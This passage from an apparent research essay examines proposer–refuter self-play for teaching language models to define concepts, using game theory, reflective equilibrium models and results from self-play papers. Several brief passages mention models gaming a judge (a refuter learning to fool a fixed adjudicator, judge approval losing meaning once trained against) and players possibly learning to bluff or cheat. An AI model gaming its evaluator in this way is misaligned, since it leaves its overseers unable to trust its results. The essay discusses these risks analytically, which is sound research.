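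For a judge like Opus 4.5, $e$ is hard to estimate. Individual raters rejected 53% of the counterexamples it accepted, but some of those rejections were probably about the definition and not the concept. If Opus correctly says that an actor isn't lying but misreads the definition, it may accept a bad counterexample even though the archived verdict is true. The proposer then makes a needless repair, but the archived verdict doesn't rule out the correct definition.

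One remedy is to eliminate a definition only when two cases count against it. With $e = 0.05$ and ten counterexamples, the correct definition then survives with probability $0.95^{10} + 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{9} \approx 0.91$, but eliminating the wrong definitions can take twice as many counterexamples. The remedy works for random errors, but a judge that is consistently wrong about bald-faced lies will make the same mistake about two different students who tell them, so the correct definition can still be eliminated.

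The $N-1$ result also assumes that the refuter finds a counterexample whenever one exists. A weak refuter lets the chain stop too early. When a teacher can't be relied on to assess a whole definition, Angluin suggests testing it on randomly drawn cases with known verdicts instead. A definition that gets 5% of cases wrong would pass 59 such tests with probability $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. But passing only shows that the definition does well on the kind of case the developer draws. Bald-faced lies are presumably rare among ordinary statements, so a definition could pass easily and still get all of them wrong.

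### If exceptions are free

A proposer that can add exceptions without limit can avoid cycles by adding a clause for each new case while still getting every old case right. But its definitions never get better at predicting the next verdict.

To see why, suppose there are $m$ possible cases and the proposer can define lying by any list of them. There are then $2^m$ candidate definitions, and the majority method's limit is $\log_2 2^m = m$ counterexamples, one for each case. However many cases have been judged, exactly half of the remaining definitions count the next new case as a lie, so the archive doesn't help predict its verdict.

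Limiting the length of definitions, or penalizing length heavily enough, changes this, because most ways of sorting the cases have no short description. Fitting 50 varied cases is therefore a real test of a short definition, but not of a list of 50 exceptions, which is just a record of the results.

### If there is no correct definition

If Wittgenstein was right that games have no set of conditions in common, every candidate definition of "game" has a counterexample. A proposer that remembers its cases will then run out of candidates after proposing at most $N$, while one that forgets them can keep proposing definitions indefinitely.

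Bernard Suits disagreed with Wittgenstein and, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game, in short, as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. This covers the stressed poker professional, who accepts rules that make the money harder to win, whether or not he enjoys them. A follower of Wittgenstein could reply with children's make-believe, which has no obvious obstacle. But most of Drucker and Mahowald's raters rejected that case, so this reply might not succeed.

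Running out of candidates would be only weak evidence for Wittgenstein's view, because the same thing happens if the adjudicator gets one verdict wrong or if Suits's definition was never on the list. If a developer suspects that no definition is perfect, keeping the one with the fewest errors makes more sense than eliminating every definition that has any.

### Settling without knowing it

Angluin's learner stops when the teacher confirms that its definition is correct. A proposer usually gets no such confirmation. In the 1960s, E. Mark Gold introduced a weaker standard of success, "identification in the limit". The learner receives an endless stream of examples and makes a guess after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

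Jha and Seshia give an example with strings of symbols, restated here with numbers. The secret set contains every positive whole number except one, and the learner sees its members in any order. The learner always guesses that the missing number is the smallest one it hasn't seen. If the missing number is 7, the learner settles on the right answer once 1 to 6 have appeared. But it can never be sure, because it can't rule out that 7 will come next.

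If it's also possible that no number is missing, no method can succeed in every case from members of the set alone, because a finite run of members never rules out a gap further on. Counterexamples make the problem easy again, because the learner can guess that no number is missing, and if that's wrong, the counterexample is the missing number.

Like the guess of 7, a definition that has stood for 20 rounds may be final, or the refuter may not have reached the counterexample yet.

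*Trial and error mathematics*, which models a mathematician who chooses axioms by trial and error, shows how the problem spreads when definitions depend on one another. It uses dialectical systems, which the logician Roberto Magari introduced in the 1970s. A machine takes statements in a fixed order and accepts each one provisionally. When the accepted statements lead to a contradiction, the machine goes back to the earliest statement that produces one. Magari's original system discards that statement. A later version does the same, but after a milder problem, which the paper calls a "counterexample", it replaces the statement with a revised one. The machine then has to reconsider every statement that came after the one it discarded or replaced.

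Suppose the first statement defines assertion, the second defines lying in terms of assertion, and the third is a moral rule about lying. A change to the definition of assertion reopens the other two. The paper requires that the revisions of a statement never return to an earlier version, which rules out the cycle between the actor and the student but not endless revision. If the machine never stops revising the definition of assertion, neither of the later statements settles. If it revises each statement only finitely often, they all settle, and the statements it keeps for good are the "final theses". Even then, no program can determine in general which of the current theses are final.

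This is a reason to define the simpler terms first and keep their definitions fixed for a while before using them in others. If a chain revises "assert" and "lie" together, each change to one definition could make the other fail.

### Drifting back to what the model already thought

A memoryless chain whose steps involve chance can also settle in the sense that the share of time it spends on each definition becomes stable, even though the definition keeps changing. Research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the one before, addresses where such a chain ends up.

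Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents*, considered a line of learners. Each sees some data $d$ that the previous learner produced, adopts a hypothesis $h$, and produces data for the next. All of them start with the same prior $p(h)$, the probability they give to each hypothesis before seeing any data. They update it by Bayes' rule and then pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its updated probability. If one learner's hypothesis has the distribution $p(h)$, so does the next learner's:

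$$\sum_h p(h) \sum_d p(d \mid h)\, p(h' \mid d) = \sum_d p(d)\, p(h' \mid d) = p(h').$$

Under mild conditions, the chain approaches this distribution from any starting point. In the long run, its hypotheses reflect what the learners were inclined to believe before they saw any data, and the first learner's data no longer matter.

In a small example with invented numbers, a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the view that lying requires an intention to deceive and 0.2 to the view that it requires only an assertion. At each step, the model gives one verdict on a bald-faced lie, which fits its current view 90% of the time. The model passes only that verdict to the next step. A chain that starts from the assertion view has a 37% chance of holding the intention view after one step, 57% after two and 77% after five. The chance levels off at the prior of 80%.

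The definition game differs from this because the proposer receives counterexamples and sees the current definition, not just data that the definition produced. A correct verdict from a person can also give the proposer information missing from its prior. The result is therefore a warning about the version of the game in which a single model proposes, refutes and judges. Very little information enters that version from outside, so its definitions may drift towards the one the model would have written without any discussion.

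A developer could test for this by starting several chains from very different definitions of lying. If they all ended up close to the definition the model gives when asked directly, the exchange probably added little. Drucker and Mahowald started all the chains for a concept from the same definition, so their results can't show whether this happens.

### When the verdicts can change too

Remembering every case prevents cycles only as long as the verdicts don't change. If the adjudicator reverses its verdict on the student, the definition that requires an intention to deceive becomes viable again, and a second reversal rules it out again. The archive should therefore record which cases eliminated each definition, so that the proposer can restore the right definitions when a verdict changes.

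Philosophers often see this sort of revision as a virtue. In the method of reflective equilibrium, associated with Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, a person adjusts general principles to fit judgments about cases, and judgments to fit principles, until the two agree. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Beisbart, Betz and Brun turned the method into a model that a computer can run.

The model has a fixed pool of sentences and a fixed set of logical relations among them. A person starts with initial commitments $C_0$, the sentences they accept at the outset. At any time they have current commitments $C$ and a theory $T$, which is a set of principles. The score of this combination is

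$$Z = \alpha_A A(C,T) + \alpha_S S(T) + \alpha_F F(C \mid C_0).$$

$A$ measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. $S$ is high when a few principles imply a lot, and $F$ falls when the person gives up initial commitments. The weights $\alpha$ sum to 1. The person first chooses the best-scoring theory for their current commitments, then the best-scoring commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until neither step changes anything.

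This process always ends, because the score never falls and a finite pool of sentences allows only finitely many combinations. The person can't switch back and forth about the student, because each lasting change has to be an improvement by the same standard.

Even when the process ends, its result may not be the only reasonable one, as one of their examples shows. There are seven sentences, $s_1$ to $s_7$. The principle $s_1$ implies $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$ but rules out $s_6$, while $s_2$ implies $s_5$, $s_6$ and $s_7$ but rules out $s_4$. The person initially accepts $s_3$ to $s_7$. In the reported run, the first theory consists of $s_2$ and $s_3$, and the person gives up $s_4$ to fit it. The person then drops $s_3$ from the theory to make it simpler, and finally stops accepting $s_3$. This leaves $s_2$ as the only principle and keeps three of the five original judgments. By symmetry, the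 person could have ended with $s_1$ and kept $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$. The two results have the same score, and a random choice decides between them.

Two people could similarly reach equilibrium with different definitions of lying. One might require an intention to deceive and give up the judgment that the student lies. The other might keep that judgment and require only an assertion.

Beisbart and colleagues ran the seven-sentence model from 500 random sets of initial commitments, with weights of 0.35 for $A$, 0.55 for $S$ and 0.10 for $F$. The process reached the highest possible score in 95% of runs. In 75% of those, or about 71% of all runs, the theory also implied all the commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random across four examples, 88% of runs reached the highest score, and 65% of those, or about 57% of all runs, ended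 in full equilibrium. The process can miss the best score because each step changes either the theory or the commitments, and sometimes an improvement requires changing both at once.

These results don't readily carry over to larger problems. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants with pools of 12 to 18 sentences. In the *Summary* chapter, they describe the overall share of full equilibria as "rather low" and report that performance depends heavily on the weights and other set-up details. They also note that one philosopher's reconstruction of the trolley problem uses 25 sentences. At that size, the original model would have to compare roughly 850 billion possible sets of commitments at each revision.

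For the definition game, the fixed pool is a more basic limitation, because a refuter's job is to think of cases that nobody has considered. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which cases arrive one at a time. A case is a string of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features on which another case may differ from the central one. When an intuition about a new case conflicts with the principle, the person can ignore the intuition, move the central case, change the tolerance, or postpone the decision.

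Everybody in this model reaches an equilibrium, but only because the rules forbid anyone to reverse a judgment or consider a case more than twice. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that without such limits a person could go on reclassifying the same cases forever if no principle fitted all their intuitions. They then compared groups of ten people who worked separately, and found it surprisingly hard to get them to the same equilibrium. People who started from the same principle could end up with different ones. To agree, they had to share much more, such as their intuitions, the order of the cases and the way they dealt with conflicts.

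A developer who lets the players revise verdicts would therefore need to set the rules for revision in advance, and should reward the refuter only at the end, when it is clear which verdicts have survived. Running the same cases in several orders would also be worthwhile. If the final definition of lying depends on whether the actor or the student came first, the chain has settled, but the result is partly an accident of the order.

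## Does the training itself settle or go round in circles?

The players in the previous section kept fixed weights, so only their definitions could cycle. In training, the players themselves can also cycle, even if every verdict is correct. Each one learns to beat its current opponent, which then learns something else.

### Two definitions and two cases

Suppose the adjudicator agrees with Carson that the cheating student is lying. The proposer can choose between only two definitions of lying, "to say something you believe to be false" and the same definition with an intention to deceive added. The refuter can choose between only two cases, the actor and the student. A successful counterexample gives the refuter a reward of 1 and the proposer a reward of −1. The table shows the refuter's reward.

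| | Refuter picks the actor | Refuter picks the student |
|---|---|---|
| Definition without intent | 1 | 0 |
| Definition with intent | 0 | 1 |

This is matching pennies, a game in which two people each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the proposer leaves out intent, the refuter does best with the actor. The proposer then adds intent, the refuter switches to the student, and the proposer removes intent again.

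Let $p$ be the probability that the proposer leaves out intent, and $q$ the probability that the refuter picks the actor. The refuter's average reward is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

The refuter gains by raising $q$ when $p$ is above one half, and the proposer gains by lowering $p$ when $q$ is above one half. The game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing alone, is at $p = q = 1/2$, and the refuter wins half the time there.

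If the proposer can also use the definition "to assert something you believe to be false", and we assume that the student's denial is an assertion, neither case refutes the new definition. Its row in the table is 0 and 0, which is the best the proposer can do. As the proposer uses this definition more often, the refuter's reward falls towards zero whichever case it picks, and the cycle stops.

Cycling can therefore be a sign that the proposer hasn't yet found a better definition. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model writes. If the better definition turns up once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts includes it less than 1% of the time, and the proposer could alternate between the two bad definitions for a long time before finding it. A developer who notices the cycle could show the proposer both cases and ask for one definition that handles them.

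There may be no such definition, and the adjudicator may be wrong. If the student is not lying, the definition that requires intent gets both cases right, and the cycle would not have started with a better adjudicator.

### Averages that settle while play does not

In "fictitious play", each player responds as well as possible to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when two players do this in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average choices approach an equilibrium. In the lying game, each side would end up having used each option about half the time.

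But their current choices need not settle. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied players who keep a running total of what each option would have earned and favour the options with higher totals, without putting everything on one too quickly. They proved that if the game has an equilibrium that uses every option, and the players adjust continuously, play almost always returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it started.

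For one common learning rule, multiplicative weights, the loop in the lying game has a simple formula. The probabilities change at the rates

$$\dot p = -p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \dot q = q(1-q)(2p-1),$$

and these changes cancel so that the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ never changes. Start with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, which makes the product 0.04. By the time $p$ has fallen to 0.5, $q$ has risen to 0.8. Then $p$ falls to 0.2, $q$ falls to 0.2, and both return to where they began. At the equilibrium the product is 0.0625, so the players never get there.

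Real training moves in steps, which makes matters worse. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that play then moves away from such an equilibrium and towards the extremes, even if the steps get smaller over time. Here is the same example with fairly large steps (each round multiplies the odds of leaving out intent by $e^{1-2q}$ and the odds of picking the actor by $e^{2p-1}$):

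| Round | Proposer leaves out intent | Refuter picks the actor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 47% | 88% |
| 8 | 7% | 50% |
| 13 | 56% | 3% |
| 18 | 99% | 44% |
| Average of rounds 0–18 | 52% | 42% |

The averages are already fairly close to one half, while the swings are getting wider. This calculation uses exact average rewards. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies players who see only the results of randomly sampled choices, which is closer to how language models train, and finds that their actual behaviour also concentrates around fixed choices. A developer who checked at almost any moment would find a proposer that appeared to have settled on one definition.

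An equal mix of two definitions is no use as a definition, even though mixing can be a good strategy in poker, where it keeps the opponent guessing. The definition without intent counts both the actor and the student as liars, while the definition with intent counts neither. Choosing between the definitions at random therefore gives each person a 50% chance of being called a liar, when the actor clearly didn't lie and the student clearly did.

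Some learning rules make current play converge. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved this for an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, which anticipates the next reward from the most recent ones. Their proof assumes a mathematically well-behaved game, and a game between two large neural networks may not be one. Even if the rule did converge, the lying game would settle on the same useless mix. Adding the missing definition works better. The game then has no equilibrium that uses every option, and another theorem by Mertikopoulos and colleagues implies that the proposer converges to the definition that survives both cases.

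### Beating the latest opponent

Self-play relies on the assumption that a player that beats its latest opponent has improved in general. This is roughly true in games such as chess, where a stronger player usually beats everyone a weaker player beats. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when the assumption is false, as in rock-paper-scissors.

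The theory applies only when both players have the same role, so suppose each player brings a definition of lying and a case meant to refute the opponent's definition. A player wins if its case refutes the opponent's definition and its own definition survives.

| Player | Its definition of lying | Its case | Whom it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saying something you believe to be false | The cheating student | B, whose definition requires intent |
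| B | Saying something you believe to be false, intending to deceive | George's honest mistake | C, whose definition ignores belief |
| C | Asserting something false | The actor | A, whose definition covers actors |

If player A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three can't be ranked by strength. Training could replace C with B, B with A and then A with C. Each new player would beat the one it replaced, but after three steps training would be back at C with no improvement.

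Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player $v$ has a rating $f(v)$, and its expected result against $w$ is $f(v)-f(w)$. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents cancel its losses to others. The definition game presumably has both. A refuter that reads every clause carefully should do better against nearly any definition, while one that favours stories about actors beats only proposers that overlook actors. Nobody has measured how large each part is.

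### Remembering old opponents and old cases

One remedy is to train each player against earlier versions of its opponent as well as the latest one. In the lying game, suppose the latest refuter always picks the actor. Adding intent and switching to "assert" both work every time, so the proposer has no reason to prefer "assert", which is the better definition. Against a mixture of old refuters, half of which pick the student, adding intent loses half the time and "assert" never does, so the proposer learns to prefer "assert".

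Another remedy is to keep a population of players and choose opponents more carefully. Balduzzi and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in two related games, Colonel Blotto and Lotto. In Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. Ordinary self-play came last, training against an equal mixture of past players did better, and their own method, which trains each useful player against the opponents it already beats or ties with, did best. But ordinary self-play caught up with the simpler population methods in Blotto once the researchers kept all the players it had produced instead of only the last one, so much of the benefit there came from keeping old players.

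Their method suits refuters better than proposers. A developer could keep one refuter that specialises in counterexamples about people who aren't serious and another that specialises in accidental truths, though Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a population of refuters like these can fill up with narrow specialists whose tricks work on only one opponent. A proposer can't specialise this way, because people want one definition that holds up against every refuter. The natural arrangement is therefore a population of refuters facing a single proposer.

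The remedy that takes the least computing time is to keep an archive of cases for the whole of training, not just for one chain. The proposer is then rewarded partly for handling the actor and the student correctly every time, whichever one the refuter currently tends to raise. A set of old refuters is more flexible, because they can write new cases aimed at a new definition, but it takes far more computing time. The archive's size also matters. Pu and colleagues kept up to 16,384 tasks in their training pool and discarded the oldest first. An archive of definition cases with that rule could eventually discard the actor case, and the old mistake could come back.

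### What has kept language models stable

The earliest of the language-model experiments here, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used two safeguards. One was a penalty on moving too far from the original model. Without it, Kuba and colleagues explain, the challenger could learn to produce meaningless text that trips up the solver. The other was the quality rating described earlier, which made little difference when training began from an ordinary chat model. It mattered more for a model already trained by reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions. Self-play with the rating raised that model's win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, while self-play without it lowered the rate to 40.0%.

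Neither safeguard would stop the lying game from cycling, because the actor and the student are both sensible cases. A strong enough penalty might reduce the swings by pulling each player back towards its original behavior, but the proposer would then go back to mixing two bad definitions, which is no improvement.

Results from 2026 suggest that remembering earlier rounds matters. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Zero, a system in which a challenger writes mathematics questions and a solver trains on its own most common answers. R-Zero penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch, but not those that resemble questions in earlier batches. Over five rounds of training, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an old one rose from 71% to 84%. The average score of a 4-billion-weight model on seven mathematics tests peaked at 49.1 after three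 rounds and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to its starting score of 42.6. An 8-billion-weight model declined much less.

Li and colleagues then gave the challenger a memory of all its valid past questions and penalised it for repeating them. They also made old questions 30% of the solver's training data. The 4-billion-parameter model now improved in every round and reached 52.6. It reached 49.9 without the repetition penalty and 51.2 without the old questions in the solver's training data. They describe R-Zero's problem as cycling, but a rising share of repeats could equally mean that the challenger was running out of new questions. Questions within each round were also becoming more alike.

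Li and colleagues' way of detecting repeats could help with counterexamples. Another model turns each question into a short program with the names removed, and the system compares the programs. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits then looks the same as one about cars and wheels. For lying, a model could reduce each case to what the speaker says, believes and intends, which would show when a new case repeats George's mistake under another name. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work for problems that are hard to turn into code, and stories about liars may be among them.

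Penalising repeats is also risky with definitions. If the proposer drops the intention to deceive from its definition, the actor is the right counterexample, even if the refuter has used him before. The developer should therefore test every new definition against the archive automatically, and penalise the refuter only when it adds nothing to the archive.

Other recent systems also use memory. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer sees examples from a limited store of past problems, to encourage variety, and the solver trains on the same store. *SPADE* combines a memory with documents from a large text collection, so that the model designing the tasks has more than its own ideas to start from. *SPADE* reports that both the memory and the documents were critical. With a 30-billion-weight model, it beat training on a fixed set of tasks by an average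 of 5.3 points across eight tests.

SPADE also has a reward that might suit a refuter. The designer writes a hint for each task, and its reward is the solver's score with the hint minus the score without it. An impossible task earns nothing because the hint doesn't help, and an easy one earns nothing because the solver doesn't need the hint. A refuter could likewise attach a hint to the student's case, such as "ask whether he vouches for what he says", and earn a reward if the proposer finds a good repair only with the hint. This would favour counterexamples that the proposer is nearly ready to learn from. The adjudicator would have to make sure that the hint didn't contain the repaired definition.

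### Telling cycling from other failures

Training can also fail because one player wins outright, because both players narrow to a few topics, or because the adjudicator changes. The refuter's win rate alone isn't enough to tell these failures apart. A rate that stays near 50% could mean that both players are improving together, going round in circles quickly, or settling on the same few stories.

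A better test is to save both players at regular intervals and play every saved refuter against every saved proposer. If training is making general progress, later proposers should lose less often to all the refuters, including old ones. In the lying game, the results would instead form a chessboard pattern, with refuters that pick the actor beating every proposer that leaves out intent, however recent. *DARC* (2026) applied this kind of test to a reproduction of R-Zero and found that later solvers were not consistently better on earlier questions, and that later questions were not consistently harder. It attributes this to the solver's updates, because a change that was right for the challenger can become wrong once the solver changes. The results from Li and colleagues' corrected system were more orderly. On first-round questions, the first-round solver answered 55.0% correctly and the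 fifth-round solver answered 60.5%.

| Outcome | Refuter's win rate | Saved refuters against saved proposers | New cases | Old exchanges, judged again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Often swings up and down | Some old refuters beat new proposers again | Old cases return | Same verdicts |
| One player wins outright | Stays near 0 or 1 | Recent versions hardly differ | May keep changing | Same verdicts |
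| Narrowing | Can look normal | Can look like progress | More and more alike | Same verdicts |
| The adjudicator changes | Can move even if both players are frozen | Depends on which adjudicator rules | May follow its new preferences | Different verdicts |

When one player always wins, learning stops, as it did for the conjecturer in theorem proving. Pu and colleagues saw a slower stall in an otherwise healthy run. Their solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, gained more slowly from old tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving. In a similar run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new tasks were by then good enough to enter the training pool. When the researchers relaxed the filter slightly after 150 steps, letting in some bad tasks, accuracy at step 450 was 0.42, compared with 0.67 under the strict filter. For definitions, this suggests bringing in outside cases when the refuter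 runs out of new ones, and keeping the adjudicator's standards unchanged. Outside cases would also show whether the proposer is winning because its definition is good or because the refuter is weak.

Narrowing is easy to miss, since the players can do very well on the topics they have left. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that long conversations between copies of a model tend to drift into the same few patterns, whatever topic they start with. The developer should track how similar the new cases are to one another and report results for each concept separately, because an overall average can hide a collapse. In one of Pu and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the task the model was training for had fallen almost to zero, while the average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting level.

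The adjudicator can change only if the developer trains it too, for example on new human verdicts. A fixed adjudicator that the refuter has learned to fool is a different problem, because its verdicts on old cases stay the same. If a trained adjudicator reverses its verdict on the student, the lying game changes. The definition with intent then survives both cases, and the proposer settles on it until the verdict changes again. The log would show definitions going back and forth, as in matching pennies, but adding a better definition might not stop this. So the developer should first re-judge a fixed set of old exchanges to see whether the verdicts have changed, and should use one frozen copy of the adjudicator throughout any comparison of saved players.

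With ten saved versions of each player and 50 attacks per pair, that comparison takes 5,000 rulings, which is cheap with a model as judge. But each pair's result would be uncertain by up to about 14 percentage points either way, so a surprising result from a single pair would be weak evidence.

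## Would a model that wins this game reason better about concepts?

Self-play on definitions could teach a model to write better counterexamples, write better definitions, or reason better about concepts in tasks very different from the game. A developer who wants a model to give sound advice about honesty cares mostly about its reasoning outside the game, but a high win rate is evidence only of how well it plays.

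A refuter can improve a great deal by learning a stock of reusable cases, because it needs only one case that a definition gets wrong. An actor can seem to promise, apologise or accuse as well as lie, so the same case can be a counterexample to many definitions. A refuter that tried actors, accidents and people under threat in turn would often find a sound counterexample. But a proposer's definition has to get every case right, and knowing more stories about actors doesn't help the proposer find a condition that handles both the actor and the cheating student.

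Practice at refuting can do harm. The small model that Zouak and colleagues trained to imitate correct counterexamples stopped recognising true theorems. A refuter with the same problem would be a poor adviser, because it would claim to find a fatal flaw in every argument, including the good ones.

Learning to write better definitions may not improve conceptual reasoning either. A proposer might simply remember which definitions survived for the concepts it trained on. Even if it learns to define new concepts well, that may not help with the many kinds of conceptual reasoning that involve no definitions. For instance, seeing why the objection about Aunt Dahlia fails requires noticing that a report of somebody's moral belief is a factual claim.

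### Evidence from other games

Several experiments have tested whether self-play on one game makes a model better at other tasks. In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to make a defender say it by accident, while the defender tries to guess it. A program decides who won by searching the conversation for the word. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) had two models imitate GPT-4's play and then play three rounds against copies of themselves. Both improved on a set of eight tests, most of which measured reasoning.

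A control model that imitated GPT-4 and then trained on ordinary instructions and answers made more than half of that gain without self-play. The type of game also mattered. Self-play on two non-adversarial games, Twenty Questions and one about guessing cities, left LLaMA-2-7B with a lower average than before any training. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the city game covers too few topics. They also acknowledge that their players may have learned to bluff or cheat, a possibility they did not study closely.

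The Critic-Discernment Game is closer to proposer–refuter self-play. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a "prover" solved mathematics problems with known answers. A helpful critic pointed out the mistake if the solution was wrong, and a misleading critic invented one if it was right. The prover had to decide whether to change its answer without knowing which critic it faced.

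Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only slightly at solving the harder problems, from 49.4% to 51.7%, but much more at judging whether a step in a solution was correct, from 55.4% to 67.5%. Skill at criticism can therefore grow much faster than skill at solving problems. However, GPT-4o labeled the faulty steps, so some of the labels may be wrong.

Both critics were necessary. Before training, asking the model to recheck its answers to the harder problems raised its accuracy by 1.0 point. After training with only the misleading critic, rechecking lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and after training with only the helpful critic, it lowered accuracy by 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that a prover trained with only one kind of critic learns either to trust it too much or to ignore it. A proposer would likewise need to face both good and bad counterexamples and be rewarded for rejecting the bad ones,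 an option Drucker and Mahowald's proposers did not have.

In *GameSmith*, the most recent and largest of these experiments, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new board, card and negotiation games, and checked each game automatically. A small model first learned to imitate a larger model's play and written reasoning in these games, and then played against itself. The researchers tested it on 13 sets of questions about mathematics, general knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects.

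Most of the improvement came from imitation. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing the games raised its average score from 45.5 to 62.5. Training it instead on the same amount of the larger model's text about ordinary reasoning problems raised the score to 60.8. With Mistral-Nemo, the ordinary problems worked better than the games by 5.8 points. When Li and colleagues removed the larger model's reasoning and kept only its moves, Qwen's score fell to 28.8, so the games helped only when the training text included that reasoning.

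Self-play then added 0.3 to 2.8 points across four models. With an older method of computing the training signal, two of the four models ended slightly worse than before self-play.

The table shows one model from each experiment. The rows use different tests, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

| Game | Who or what decides the outcome | Before training | Comparison without self-play | After self-play |
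|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Taboo (LLaMA-2-7B) | A program that searches for the word | 49.2 | 51.2 (imitation, then ordinary instructions) | 52.6 |
| Critic-Discernment Game (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | An answer key | 42.5 | 43.4 (training on its own correct solutions) | 45.5 |
| GameSmith's games (Qwen3-4B-Base) | The rules of each game | 45.5 | 62.5 (imitation only) | 64.9 |

Self-play beat the comparison by a modest 1.4 to 2.4 points, in games where a program could determine the winner. None of the three experiments was designed to test philosophical reasoning. Two included the broad knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but multiple-choice philosophy questions made up only a small part of the average score. Cooper and colleagues found that extra reasoning barely helped models judge philosophical critiques, which is a reason not to assume that gains on logic puzzles would extend to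 philosophical reasoning.

Training on a wider variety of games seems to help. With the same amount of training data, GameSmith's imitation stage averaged 59.1 with four families of games and 63.5 with 23. *Stratagem* (2026), another paper on game self-play, reports that training on several games gave the best results on six of nine tests. Training briefly on each of many concepts is therefore probably better than perfecting a few definitions.

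### Why anyone wants models that can do philosophy

Carlsmith gives a practical reason to want this skill. People learn a concept such as manipulation from a limited range of cases, much as a model learns from its training data. Philosophy is one way to work out how the concept applies to cases unlike those, a problem machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution generalisation. Many such cases will arise for an AI system that predicts people's reactions far better than any advertiser could.

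The system can't always ask a person what to do, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. Even when it can ask, its choice of how to describe its plan may itself be manipulative if it knows that one description will get a yes and another will get a no.

The main argument for proposer–refuter self-play is that it would give a model a lot of practice at applying concepts to unfamiliar cases. But Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do philosophy that people would endorse from the disposition to do it. He worries more about the disposition, because he expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability anyway, though perhaps later than people need it.

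The game mainly trains the capability. It rewards a model for defending a definition when asked for one, but nothing in the reward would make the model stop halfway through writing a fundraising letter to ask whether a sentence is manipulative. Carlsmith would especially like to train models on examples of someone meeting a conceptual question during practical work. He finds these more useful than the theoretical arguments typical of academic papers, but the game is more like those arguments.

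### Plausible definitions and true ones

Even if the game works as intended and thoughtful people find the resulting definitions highly plausible, the definitions could still be wrong. Intelligent people have found incompatible philosophies convincing, partly depending on where they started, as the differences between analytic, continental and non-Western traditions suggest. Training a model to produce what people find plausible therefore gives little assurance that its output is true.

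It also makes mistakes in a model's philosophy harder to find. People can look for them by asking whether the model's conclusions seem plausible, but this works much less well if the model has trained to seem plausible. In arithmetic, approval from Zhou's judge likewise meant very little once a model had trained to win it.

A more cautious developer would train the model in some other way, find independent reasons to think it competent at philosophy, and use plausibility only to catch errors. Ideally, people would first understand what makes philosophical reasoning good, a question studied in metaphilosophy. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the computer engineer Wei Dai discusses whether metaphilosophy has to be solved before anyone can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future.

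A supporter of the game can reply that for many ordinary concepts, what is true doesn't differ much from what people find plausible after careful thought. If every competent speaker who thought carefully about the actor agreed that he wasn't lying, it is hard to see what could make him a liar. Carlsmith aims for "human-like" philosophy for a related reason. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, particularly in ethics, even though people care a lot how they are extended.

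This reply is convincing for "sandwich" and fairly convincing for "lie", but it doesn't cover everything. Whether an octopus feels pain does not depend on how people use the word "pain". Careful reflection can also lead people to different definitions of the same word, as the formal models of reflective equilibrium suggest. Carlsmith accepts this possibility and compares asking whose philosophy a system should follow to asking whose values it should have.

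Supporters can also point out that the cautious plan relies on plausibility too, because somebody has to judge whether the independent reasons are good. In a discussion published by Forethought, one participant suggests checking that models get the right answers to philosophical cases about which people are already confident. Another would also ask whether the models' reasoning norms seem plausible in their own right. One such norm might be keeping a word's meaning fixed throughout an argument.

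The objector could accept these checks if the developer keeps them out of the reward. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a developer could train on the game without treating a win as evidence that a definition is true.

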